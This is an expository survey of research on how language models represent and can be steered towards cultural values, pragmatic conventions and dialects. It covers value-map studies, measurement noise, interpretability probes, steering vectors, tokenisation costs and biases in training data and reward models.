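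Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a rule applies and whether the person followed it. Small models have trouble separating these questions. When shown the rule, the five small models labeled it irrelevant 38 percentage points more often if the character had broken it than if the character had obeyed it. The two larger models showed no such gap.

### Putting a model on the map of values

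The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their beliefs since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its measures to map the world's cultures. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists these measures, which cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two indices called post-materialism and autonomy. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include well-being and tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

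*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, September 2024) set the pattern for placing language models on this map. The researchers put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They began the prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and instructed the model to reply with a score and no reasons. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine other openings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

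The next step is to express each answer relative to the human ones. If r is the model's answer to question i, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, then

zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ.

If people average 4 on a ten-point question, with a standard deviation of 3, a model that answers 10 is two standard deviations above the human average (z = 2).

Principal component analysis then reduces the ten numbers to two. It finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation in people's answers, and Tao and colleagues applied the same weights to the model's answers. If PC₁ and PC₂ are the two sums, the model's position is

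x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38,  y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01,

averaged over the ten wordings. The distance to a country is the length of a straight line between the two points.

On the map of cultural values, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side, closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. They differed more on the vertical axis, but there was no trend from older to newer models.

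The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so respondents at the same point on the map can still disagree on many questions. A country's point is also an average over many people with differing views, whereas a model's point comes from a few nearly identical replies. GPT-4o's closeness to Finland means that its scores on the two axes are about the same as the Finnish average, not that it would reproduce the range of opinion in Finland. For this reason, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compare whole distributions of answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They warn that a model can be fluent in a language without representing the values of the people who speak it.

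### Whether the position means anything

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models to test three assumptions behind such surveys: that answers stay stable when only the format changes, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can steer a model towards a culture's views.

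One stability test used 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reordering the options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

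Results on one issue also failed to predict results on another. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by all six of Hofstede's cultural scores, then by smaller sets of them. Groups based on only one or two scores matched the full grouping about as well as chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so describing a culture with two scores is a problem in either case.

When prompted to answer as a person from a given country, the models gave answers that were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Automatically optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9. Part of the gap is probably an effect of averaging, because a country's average answer tends to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model picks a single option that may be at one end. Tao and colleagues had found a less severe problem on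 their ten questions, where naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's in 71% of cases, although for Finland the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries appeared. They take this as a warning against reading forced choices as deep preferences. The warning is reasonable, but forced choices still matter because some real uses also lack a neutral option, such as when an employer asks a model to rank ten applicants.

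### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They wanted to know how much of a model's answer is noise. For model m and question q, they defined

NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q).

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. The second term, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the prompt, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question.

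If seed noise is 0.3, prompt noise is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0 (invented values), the ratio of noise to spread is (0.3 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.2. Asking this model the question once cannot show that it differs from the other models, because a new seed or a politer prompt could produce a difference of the same size. There is even less basis for attributing the difference to the culture of the model's developers.

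The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs (42%) that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, twelve times the distance that Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Finland.

The 42% depends on how one combines the two sources of noise. If they are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. In the invented example this is √(0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.95, so the ratio falls just below 1 and the question passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the plain sum as an upper bound, so 49 is the highest count their data support. But they may have underestimated the seed noise of the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed noise of exactly zero because Anthropic's interface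 offers no way to set the seed.

The name of the denominator, σ_culture, can also mislead, because it measures how far models differ from one another and uses no human data. If 12 models all answered 9 or 10 on a question where people average 4, the spread between models would be tiny and the ratio could easily exceed 1, even though the models clearly lean the same way. A high ratio undermines claims about how one model differs from the rest, but has little effect on claims about what the models have in common.

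This explains how Nguyen and Ahmad could find so much noise and still replicate the main result. All ten models they could place on the map were in the self-expressive half, including the four from Chinese developers. They could not place the other two because those models refused some of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, gave none on national pride. These are among the questions on which cultures differ most, so refusals remove some of the most informative data.

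Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explain the shared lean, since models built for Chinese users show it too. Their evidence does not fully support this doubt, because they asked every question in English and the Chinese models had also learned from English text. Nine of the 12 models they tested also had at most eight billion parameters. The shared lean towards self-expression is well supported for English prompts, but a statement such as "GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to Sweden" is not.

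Even a ratio of zero would show only that an answer is reliable, meaning that it is the same each time. The answer must also be valid, meaning that it measures what the researcher says it measures. A model that always answers 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable is perfectly reliable, but that answer may not predict how the model advises a gay teenager in Amman.

### From answers to behaviour

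Branco and colleagues argue that neither value surveys nor trivia capture culture. They note that Portuguese people mostly live in buildings of three to seven floors, but nobody in Portugal regards this as part of Portuguese culture. Questions about what people "usually" do invite clichés, and translating them between countries can produce absurd ones, such as asking in Mandarin what the Chinese eat at Thanksgiving. They reject value surveys because people who differ in class and education can share a culture, as lovers of *fado* music do.

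The objection is strong when someone reports a trivia score as "cultural alignment", but weaker for more modest uses, since an assistant that plans dinners needs to know when people eat. Branco and colleagues also dismiss a test of Persian *taarof* as too narrow, but that test is more useful than a broad one for a model that has to decline an offer of tea in Tehran.

Observing how a model behaves can reveal failures that don't show up when it is questioned directly. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 norms and asked 21 models whether each was universal, like the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, like the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Six models classified more than 97% of the norms correctly. The researchers then gave the models plausible but false statements about the same norms, for instance that a local custom applies to everyone.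 The six models accepted the false statement or gave other wrong guidance in 40 to 42% of cases.

These failure rates are probably too high. About two fifths of the statements attribute one country's custom to a neighbouring country, and neighbours often share customs. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks in rice, so a model that accepted this as a Japanese rule would be right but could still be marked wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and also graded the replies. But the general finding that a model can label a norm correctly and fail to use it fits the comprehension results, in which some models recognised an appropriate sentence more often than they produced one.

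Open-ended answers have to be graded, either by people or by another model. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded the answers of eight models. They scored the quality of the Igbo separately from the truth of the content, so that fluent but false answers would not count as knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times as high on knowledge as the next best model. Human grading is slow, and *CRISP* (2026) instead used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how appropriate models' behaviour was in 222 situations. Its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another (0.73 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant norm, which is a large advantage over grading from its own knowledge.

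OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a similar approach on a larger scale. For this benchmark, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, with weighted criteria for a good answer to each question. A model checks which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, so the scores are unsuitable for ranking its models against other companies' models.

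Behavioural tests can also give unstable answers. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. The preference between individualist and collectivist letters depended on whether the prompt addressed the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. For some other contrasts, the result changed when the prompt asked for reasons before the rating. The laboratory technician who credited her colleagues might therefore pass under one prompt and fail under another, so an employer should test the exact prompt it intends to use and several rewordings of it.

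A developer can test for a model's default by asking the same open question twice, once naming a country and once not. If the model gives a good Moroccan answer when the prompt mentions Morocco and an American one when it names no country, the model has the Moroccan knowledge but defaults to American answers. If both answers are American, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and fail to use it. Researchers have begun to examine the internal workings of models to distinguish these two cases.

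## Finding and adjusting cultural and pragmatic knowledge inside a model

A model that lacks the Moroccan answer needs more training data, but one that has the answer and fails to use it needs a better way of eliciting it, which is usually much cheaper.

### Missing or unused

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this gap in seven models. They took accuracy in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted accuracy in the local language with no country named. Each question in their own tests offered a local option and an American one. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 22 for the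 larger Gemma-2-27B. It shrank sharply when they put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question, which means that much of the knowledge was already in the models.

However, the comparison changes the language as well as the cue. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya-8B in Bengali, and some of it may reflect the model's poor Bengali. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects by testing about 80 models on both culture-specific and culture-neutral questions, in English and in the languages of 13 places. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 19 points lower on questions about Ireland in Irish than in English. If it also lost 25 points on culture-neutral questions in Irish (an invented figure), the smaller loss on questions about Ireland would mean that using Irish had improved its access to knowledge about Ireland by 6 points.

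The study found such an advantage for the local language in nearly all settings, though the models' weaker command of the language usually hid it. In those cases the remedy is more training in Irish, and more facts about Ireland may not be needed.

### Linear probes

Questions reveal only the knowledge that some prompt brings out, so researchers also examine a model's internal activations. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector (a list) of activations for every token. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something about the text from such a vector:

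probability = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used probes to look for traces of 22 countries in Gemma-2-9B. They gathered 4,334 statements about local customs, roughly half from an existing collection and half written by GPT-4.1. Before probing, they removed the country names, so a statement about Canada might be only that maple syrup is used in many dishes. The best probe identified the country with a macro-F1 score of 53.2%, against 4.5% for guessing. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false identifications and weights each country equally. A perfect score was impossible because a statement such as "tea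 is popular" fits many countries.

The 53.2% result is weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than it seems. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it could learn the link between maple syrup and Canada from the labels, even if the model represents only that the sentence is about maple syrup. A classifier that counts words would be a more informative baseline than guessing.

### Sparse autoencoders and country prototypes

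Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, give the standard form:

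z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first equation turns the activations h into features z, with ReLU replacing negative values with zero. The second uses those features to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b until ĥ is close to h. The autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer, of which at most 32 are active for any token. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and researchers identify it by reading the passages that activate the feature.

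Khanuja and colleagues used such features to build what they call cultural embeddings. For each statement, they recorded the highest value that each feature reached on any token. They then calculated the mutual information between a feature's activation A and the country C,

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))],

which is zero when the activation gives no clue to the country. They kept the top-ranked features until these held a tenth of the total. Averaging the kept features over a country's statements gave that country's prototype.

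They illustrate the method with an invented example in which three features remain after selection: rice, baseball and tea. A fourth, breakfast, drops out because it is equally active for every country. The prototypes are (4.67, 0, 1.67) for Japan, (0, 4.33, 0) for the United States and (0, 0, 5) for the United Kingdom. To find the country closest to a new text, they subtract the average prototype from both the text's values and each prototype, then compare directions by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The text "A warm cup of tea" scores 0.96 for the UK, −0.28 for Japan and −0.60 for the US.

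Khanuja and colleagues applied this measure to Gemma-2-9B's answers to 24 creative prompts that named no country. The answers were closest to the US prototype in 33.1% of cases and to the UK prototype in 26.9%, or 60% together. But the method assigns every answer to a country, even an explanation of photosynthesis or a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars. The result suggests that the model leans Anglophone, but it doesn't mean that readers would recognize 60% of the answers as American or British.

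The features also show what a model associates with each country. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. The most distinctive features for Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for its European neighbours concern food and culture.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to shift its output. The usual recipe is to average the activations for prompts that have some property, such as mentioning Turkey, and subtract the average for matching prompts that lack it. If v is the difference, the intervention is

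h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The model's parameters stay as they were, and setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

Khanuja and colleagues instead build v from their prototypes. They subtract the average of the other countries' prototypes from the target country's, then use the autoencoder's decoder to turn the result back into ordinary activations. In the invented example, steering towards Japan changes rice by +4.67, baseball by −2.17 and tea by −0.83. Tea goes down, although people in Japan drink it, because the British prototype has so much more of it. A vector built this way strengthens what sets a country apart and weakens what it shares with others, as national clichés do. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures, but they did not measure this.

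They compared steering alone with a prompt that began with "I am from" and the country's name. For Gemma-2-9B, the steered text won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of its cultural details. Text produced with both methods together beat text from the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

Two language models judged these comparisons, and the researchers recorded a tie when the models disagreed. No one from the 22 countries rated the texts. A model that lacks information about a rare Thai custom can't tell it from an invented one. The choice of steering strength, α, also favoured steering. For each country, the researchers picked the lowest α at which the steered text outscored the prompted text and kept a fluency score of at least 5 out of 10. If they chose α and tested it on the same prompts,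 as seems likely, some of the wins come from that selection.

The results also varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost three, which suggests the model had Thai knowledge it was not using. Steering towards Egypt won five and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, the result reversed to 13 wins and five losses, and Khanuja and colleagues have no explanation for this.

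Steering did less well on questions with a right answer. Veselovsky and colleagues made their steering vectors from prompts with and without a sentence naming the country. For Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gave the local answer 56% of the time with no cue, 70% with steering and 91% when the prompt named the country. But naming the country made the model's stories more alike, and an LLM judge rated them as more stereotyped than the steered ones. Naming the country is therefore the better choice for factual questions, such as when people usually eat dinner, while steering may be worth the extra effort for fiction.

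A vector averaged from the other countries, excluding Turkey, still reached 68%, so most of the effect came from something like "answer for the local place" rather than anything specifically Turkish. The vector could also have worked by steering the model away from the American answer, which was always one of the options, but this is less likely because Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture.

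### How far culture separates from language

If a model stored a culture only as part of its language, developers could not adjust one without disturbing the other. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to one culture in texts from six: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each neuron they measured how often it was active in each culture's texts, rescaled the six rates to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy

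H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ,

where pₘ is the rescaled rate for culture m. Entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active for one culture only and about 1.79 for one that is equally active for all six. They labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons, then found language neurons in the same way from Wikipedia text.

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not specific to the associated language. Switching off only these "pure" culture neurons did about 76% as much damage as switching off all the culture neurons. The damage mainly affected the targeted culture, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The pattern held in all four models tested, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

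These figures may overstate the separation. Namazifard and Galke paired each culture with one language, and their cultural texts included proverbs, poems and dialogue, while their language texts were encyclopedia articles. A neuron that responds to informal Persian could therefore count as a pure culture neuron. Comparing cultures that share a language, such as Morocco and Iraq, would be a better test, and the benchmark in *YaPO* (2026) includes such cultures. Namazifard and Galke also measured damage only as perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text, so it is unknown whether the neurons affect the advice a model gives.

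A different ranking method might also have picked out different neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for neurons specific to English or Chinese. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's predictions, switching off the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but switching off the top English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons in nine of the models by activation strength, switching off each language's top neurons hurt that language more than the other in seven. The 56.7% is best read as the result of one method with one cut-off.

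### Honorifics and omitted subjects in Japanese

Pragmatic knowledge may be harder to locate than cultural facts because it depends on the situation. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, using 56 pairs of scenarios for each of four phenomena. The two scenarios in a pair differ in one pragmatic respect, such as whether the speaker is addressing a client's senior manager. Braun trained probes on the last token of the prompt, then checked how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario.

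| | Probe accuracy (%) | Preference changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | 96 | 93 |
| Omitted subjects | 48 | 77 |
| In-group and out-group verbs | 38 | 79 |
| Indirect refusals | 95 | 43 |

For honorifics, the two measures agree. The model's activations distinguish levels of politeness before it writes a word, and its preferences change with those levels. Japanese speakers also routinely leave out the subject when context makes it clear. For these omitted subjects, the probe did no better than chance, yet the model's preference changed in about three quarters of cases. Braun concludes that the model works out the missing subject while producing the answer. The prompt's activations may instead have contained the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. Either way, a failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

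Indirect refusals show the opposite error, in which high probe accuracy is mistaken for understanding. The probe reached 95% accuracy, but the model's preferences barely changed with the scenario. Braun attributes the high accuracy to wording differences between the paired prompts that were unrelated to refusal, which the probe had probably learned to recognise.

The figures for honorifics need checking too. Braun also reports that the model preferred the correct continuation in 55% of one set of scenarios and 34% of the other. With those shares, its preference could change in at most 89% of pairs, so the 93% must come from a different scoring method or be wrong. Even if the 93% is correct, it shows only that the model reacts to rank, not that it chooses the right form. Braun proposes steering vectors for these features but has not tested them.

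### What a steering vector actually changes

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Wu and colleagues found that artificially activating the individual neurons most selective for a concept garbled the output instead of bringing up the concept. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did bring up the concept. For example, a Paris direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. Intervening is therefore a better test than probing of whether a model uses information, but it can also mislead.

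Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected" raised the score of C. They then kept the same vector but changed the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Averaged over four models and three such vectors, the push towards the old letters was 3.0, compared with 4.6 before the change. The push towards the intended meanings was −0.3, slightly in the wrong direction. If they had never changed the letters, the adjustment to the model's social norms would have looked successful. On another collection of social judgements, the effect followed the meaning, so developers have to check each vector.

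Strength matters as well. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks at a low to intermediate level and then falls as the output deteriorates. They also recommend setting the strength relative to the size of the activations it is added to,

h′ = h + c‖h‖d,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, d is a direction of length 1 and c is the chosen fraction. An α of 1 can be a slight push in one model and a heavy one in another. They choose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and test them on another, a precaution that would also have made Khanuja and colleagues' win rates more convincing.

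### Steering towards cultural values

Values are harder to adjust than facts because changing one value tends to change others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned ten questions from the World Values Survey into 600 dilemmas. In one based on the question about the importance of religion, the model must decide whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They steered three models, each with three or four billion parameters, towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They derived the steering vectors from the text of the answers and shuffled the answer letters, which protects the results from most of the problem that Gao and colleagues describe.

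Combining steering with a description of the country brought the models closer to the survey's national averages than either method did alone. But steering along one axis of the cultural map also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this as

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|,

which averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three models. A developer trying to make a model's answers more secular would also make them markedly more self-expressive.

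Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are correlated among countries too (r = 0.47). But if the axes have comparable scales, that correlation predicts a side effect of only about 0.47, so the two kinds of values are more tightly linked in the models than in the survey data. Adding the country description reduced E to 0.53 in Llama but only slightly in the other two models. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) suggests a related reason for the weak result of its own steering baseline, which is that one fixed direction per country may not fit a target with six separate attributes.

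The combined method also reduced general ability. On a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.0% in the worst case and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0%. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, and companies that only rent a model through an online service usually don't have it.

A developer should therefore start by naming the place in the prompt, which takes almost no effort, and then try steering if the answers are correct but stereotyped. If the model still gives wrong answers about the place after both steps, but handles other questions in the same language well, it probably lacks the knowledge, and someone has to collect it.

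## Collecting data and training for local conventions

Much of the local text that people collect never affects a model's answers. Filters discard some of it, tokenisers make some languages take more compute to process, and translated text fills the gaps with content from another culture. Preference training can then make the model less likely to use a dialect it has learned.

### What filters remove

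Developers gather pretraining text from the web and use automatic filters to discard pages that look like spam, abuse or poor writing. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAE in 12 open collections of mostly English text. A classifier labelled 0.007% to 0.18% of documents as AAE in the general collections, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational pages. Outsiders can't check the collections behind most commercial models in this way.

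One of the collections, C4, has one version filtered with a block list of offensive words and one without the filter. Based on the published counts, the block list removed about 37% of the documents labelled AAE, compared with 8% of all documents. It also changed the mix of AAE features in the documents that remained. Omitting a form of "be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

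Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which score pages for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to discard AAE than standard English. This result probably overstates the bias, because the AAE sample consisted of web pages that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE. When three native speakers checked C4 pages in that range, they found AAE features in fewer than a third. Many of the remaining pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to reject. The 37% figure relies on the same classifier.

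Keeping all the text would not solve the problem either. The annotators judged that 51% of the filtered C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Most of the filters scored transcripts of AAE conversations higher than AAE tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Adding text from known AAE speakers would therefore probably help more than loosening the filters.

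### Tokens per word

Tokenisers split words from less common languages into more pieces. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measures this as

F = N / W,

where N is the number of tokens in a text and W the number of words. Dividing a language's F by the F for English gives its premium.

Singh and colleagues counted 1.76 to 1.96 tokens per word in Hindi and 3.82 to 4.44 in Malayalam, depending on the model, for the VakyArth questions, which are in Latin letters. Providers charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so speakers of languages with a high token premium pay more, wait longer and can fit less of a conversation into the prompt. Somide found a median premium of 1.88 across African languages on GPT-5's tokeniser, rising to 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script.

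Somide treats the premium as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, but that holds only if both languages use the same number of words. The true ratio is

N(language) / N(English) = premium × W(language) / W(English).

If a hypothetical language needed 70% as many words as English, a premium of 2 would mean 1.4 times as many tokens. Malayalam often uses one word where English uses several, so longer words also explain part of the gap between Malayalam and Hindi.

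It is harder to establish whether extra tokens make a model less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on school and law questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Languages with little training text tend to have both more tokens per word and lower accuracy, so the tokeniser may not be the cause.

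VakyArth offers some evidence that reducing the number of tokens does not by itself improve a model's performance. Singh and colleagues cite a finding that writing Indian languages in Latin letters reduces the number of tokens two- to fourfold, yet their models did better in the native scripts. How much a model has learned from text in a script seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

Lundin and colleagues also estimate that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training. But developers normally cut training text into passages of fixed length, and the cost then roughly doubles.

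Developers can choose a vocabulary that favours poorly compressed languages, or fit a new tokeniser to an existing model. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) lists methods for both. Somide found that Gemma 4 had the lowest average tokenisation premium for African languages, at 2.38, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4's tokeniser.

### What translated text leaves out

Many languages have too little web text to train a model, so developers translate English text into them. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of English web pages into 36 languages. They trained small models on the translations and compared them with models trained on text originally written in each language. Averaged over five European languages, the models trained on translations matched the other models' final score with 72% less training text, and scored about 15% higher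 with equal amounts.

The comparison favours translation in two ways. The English pages had passed a strict quality filter, so the gain may come from better documents. Many of the tests were also translated from English. On Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, the models trained on native text did better in both written forms of Norwegian.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that translated collections keep the content of their sources and don't reflect the pragmatic conventions of the target language's speakers. If a guest in an English dialogue accepts the first offer of tea, a model trained on the Persian translation learns to accept the first offer in Persian.

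Adding some native text can help a good deal. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), researchers took a model trained on translations and continued training it on a mix that included 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Its accuracy on questions about everyday cause and effect, written by Indonesians about their own culture, rose from 48.8% to 57.6%.

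### Later training and reward models

Instruction tuning and preference training use far less text than pretraining, and much of that text concerns mathematics and code. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag cultural content in public datasets from each training stage. They found it in 65% of pretraining documents, 12% of instruction examples, 18% of preference examples and under 1% of examples for training step-by-step reasoning. The share was 68% in Aya and 50% in PRISM, two datasets that people from many countries helped to write.

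The drop after pretraining is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for the later stages, and a long document is more likely to contain a cultural reference. They also sampled up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in actual training. But the change of subject matter doesn't explain the whole drop, because the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instruction data and 36% in preference data.

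Preference training introduces a further problem, because a reward model's scores determine which answers the language model learns to give. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual assumption is that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers from standard English into African American English (AAE), then checked whether the models still scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 became less accurate, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. One model favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's phone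 PIN in standard English, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 also scored the AAE version of an answer below the standard version. The evidence on AAE written by people is much less clear. On 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets and their standard equivalents, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The converted texts may have scored badly partly because they sounded artificial, since AAE speakers had rated the conversion method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the tweets are also a poor test, because reward models are designed to score responses to prompts and the tweets weren't responses to any. The drop in accuracy is more worrying because it can lead to worse advice for AAE speakers whatever dialect the model replies in.

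When prompts were in AAE, the reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English. This may not be a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A model should understand a dialect whether or not its speakers want replies in it, and Mire and colleagues argue that the speakers should decide which dialect the model uses in its replies.

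### Where better data can come from

The most direct way to capture a convention is to have native speakers write examples from scratch, but this is expensive compared with using text from the web. *CuBEs* paid annotators the standard local rate, which was $13 an hour in the United States. At that rate, having five people spend 15 minutes on each of 532 examples, the size of the training set in the Persian experiment described below, would cost about $8,600. Teaching a single convention can therefore be affordable, but nobody could commission billions of words this way. Translation at that scale is also expensive. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million hours of graphics-processor time for the part of their collection that language models translated.

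Community-led projects such as Aya let speakers choose the subjects as well as write the text, so the data is more likely to cover subjects an outside developer wouldn't think to request. This probably explains much of Aya's high share of cultural content.

Synthetic data, which a language model writes, is cheap but tends to reproduce the model's defaults. Correcting the data can help, as in *MIDB* (2025), where training on corrected synthetic instructions improved a model's answers to questions about everyday life in the BLEnD benchmark.

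A model can learn from preference data collected in several countries which answers people find offensive or inappropriate. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, collected such data from annotators of different cultures and used it to train small models. The share of harmful answers from Mistral-7B fell from 72% to 3%. But their measure counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every question would get the best possible score, 0%. Most of the test questions were hostile questions about ethnic or social groups, so a low score doesn't show that a model can handle ordinary etiquette.

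Training on survey answers is riskier. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on values from the World Values Survey also changed its accuracy on general knowledge, depending on the culture and language of the training data.

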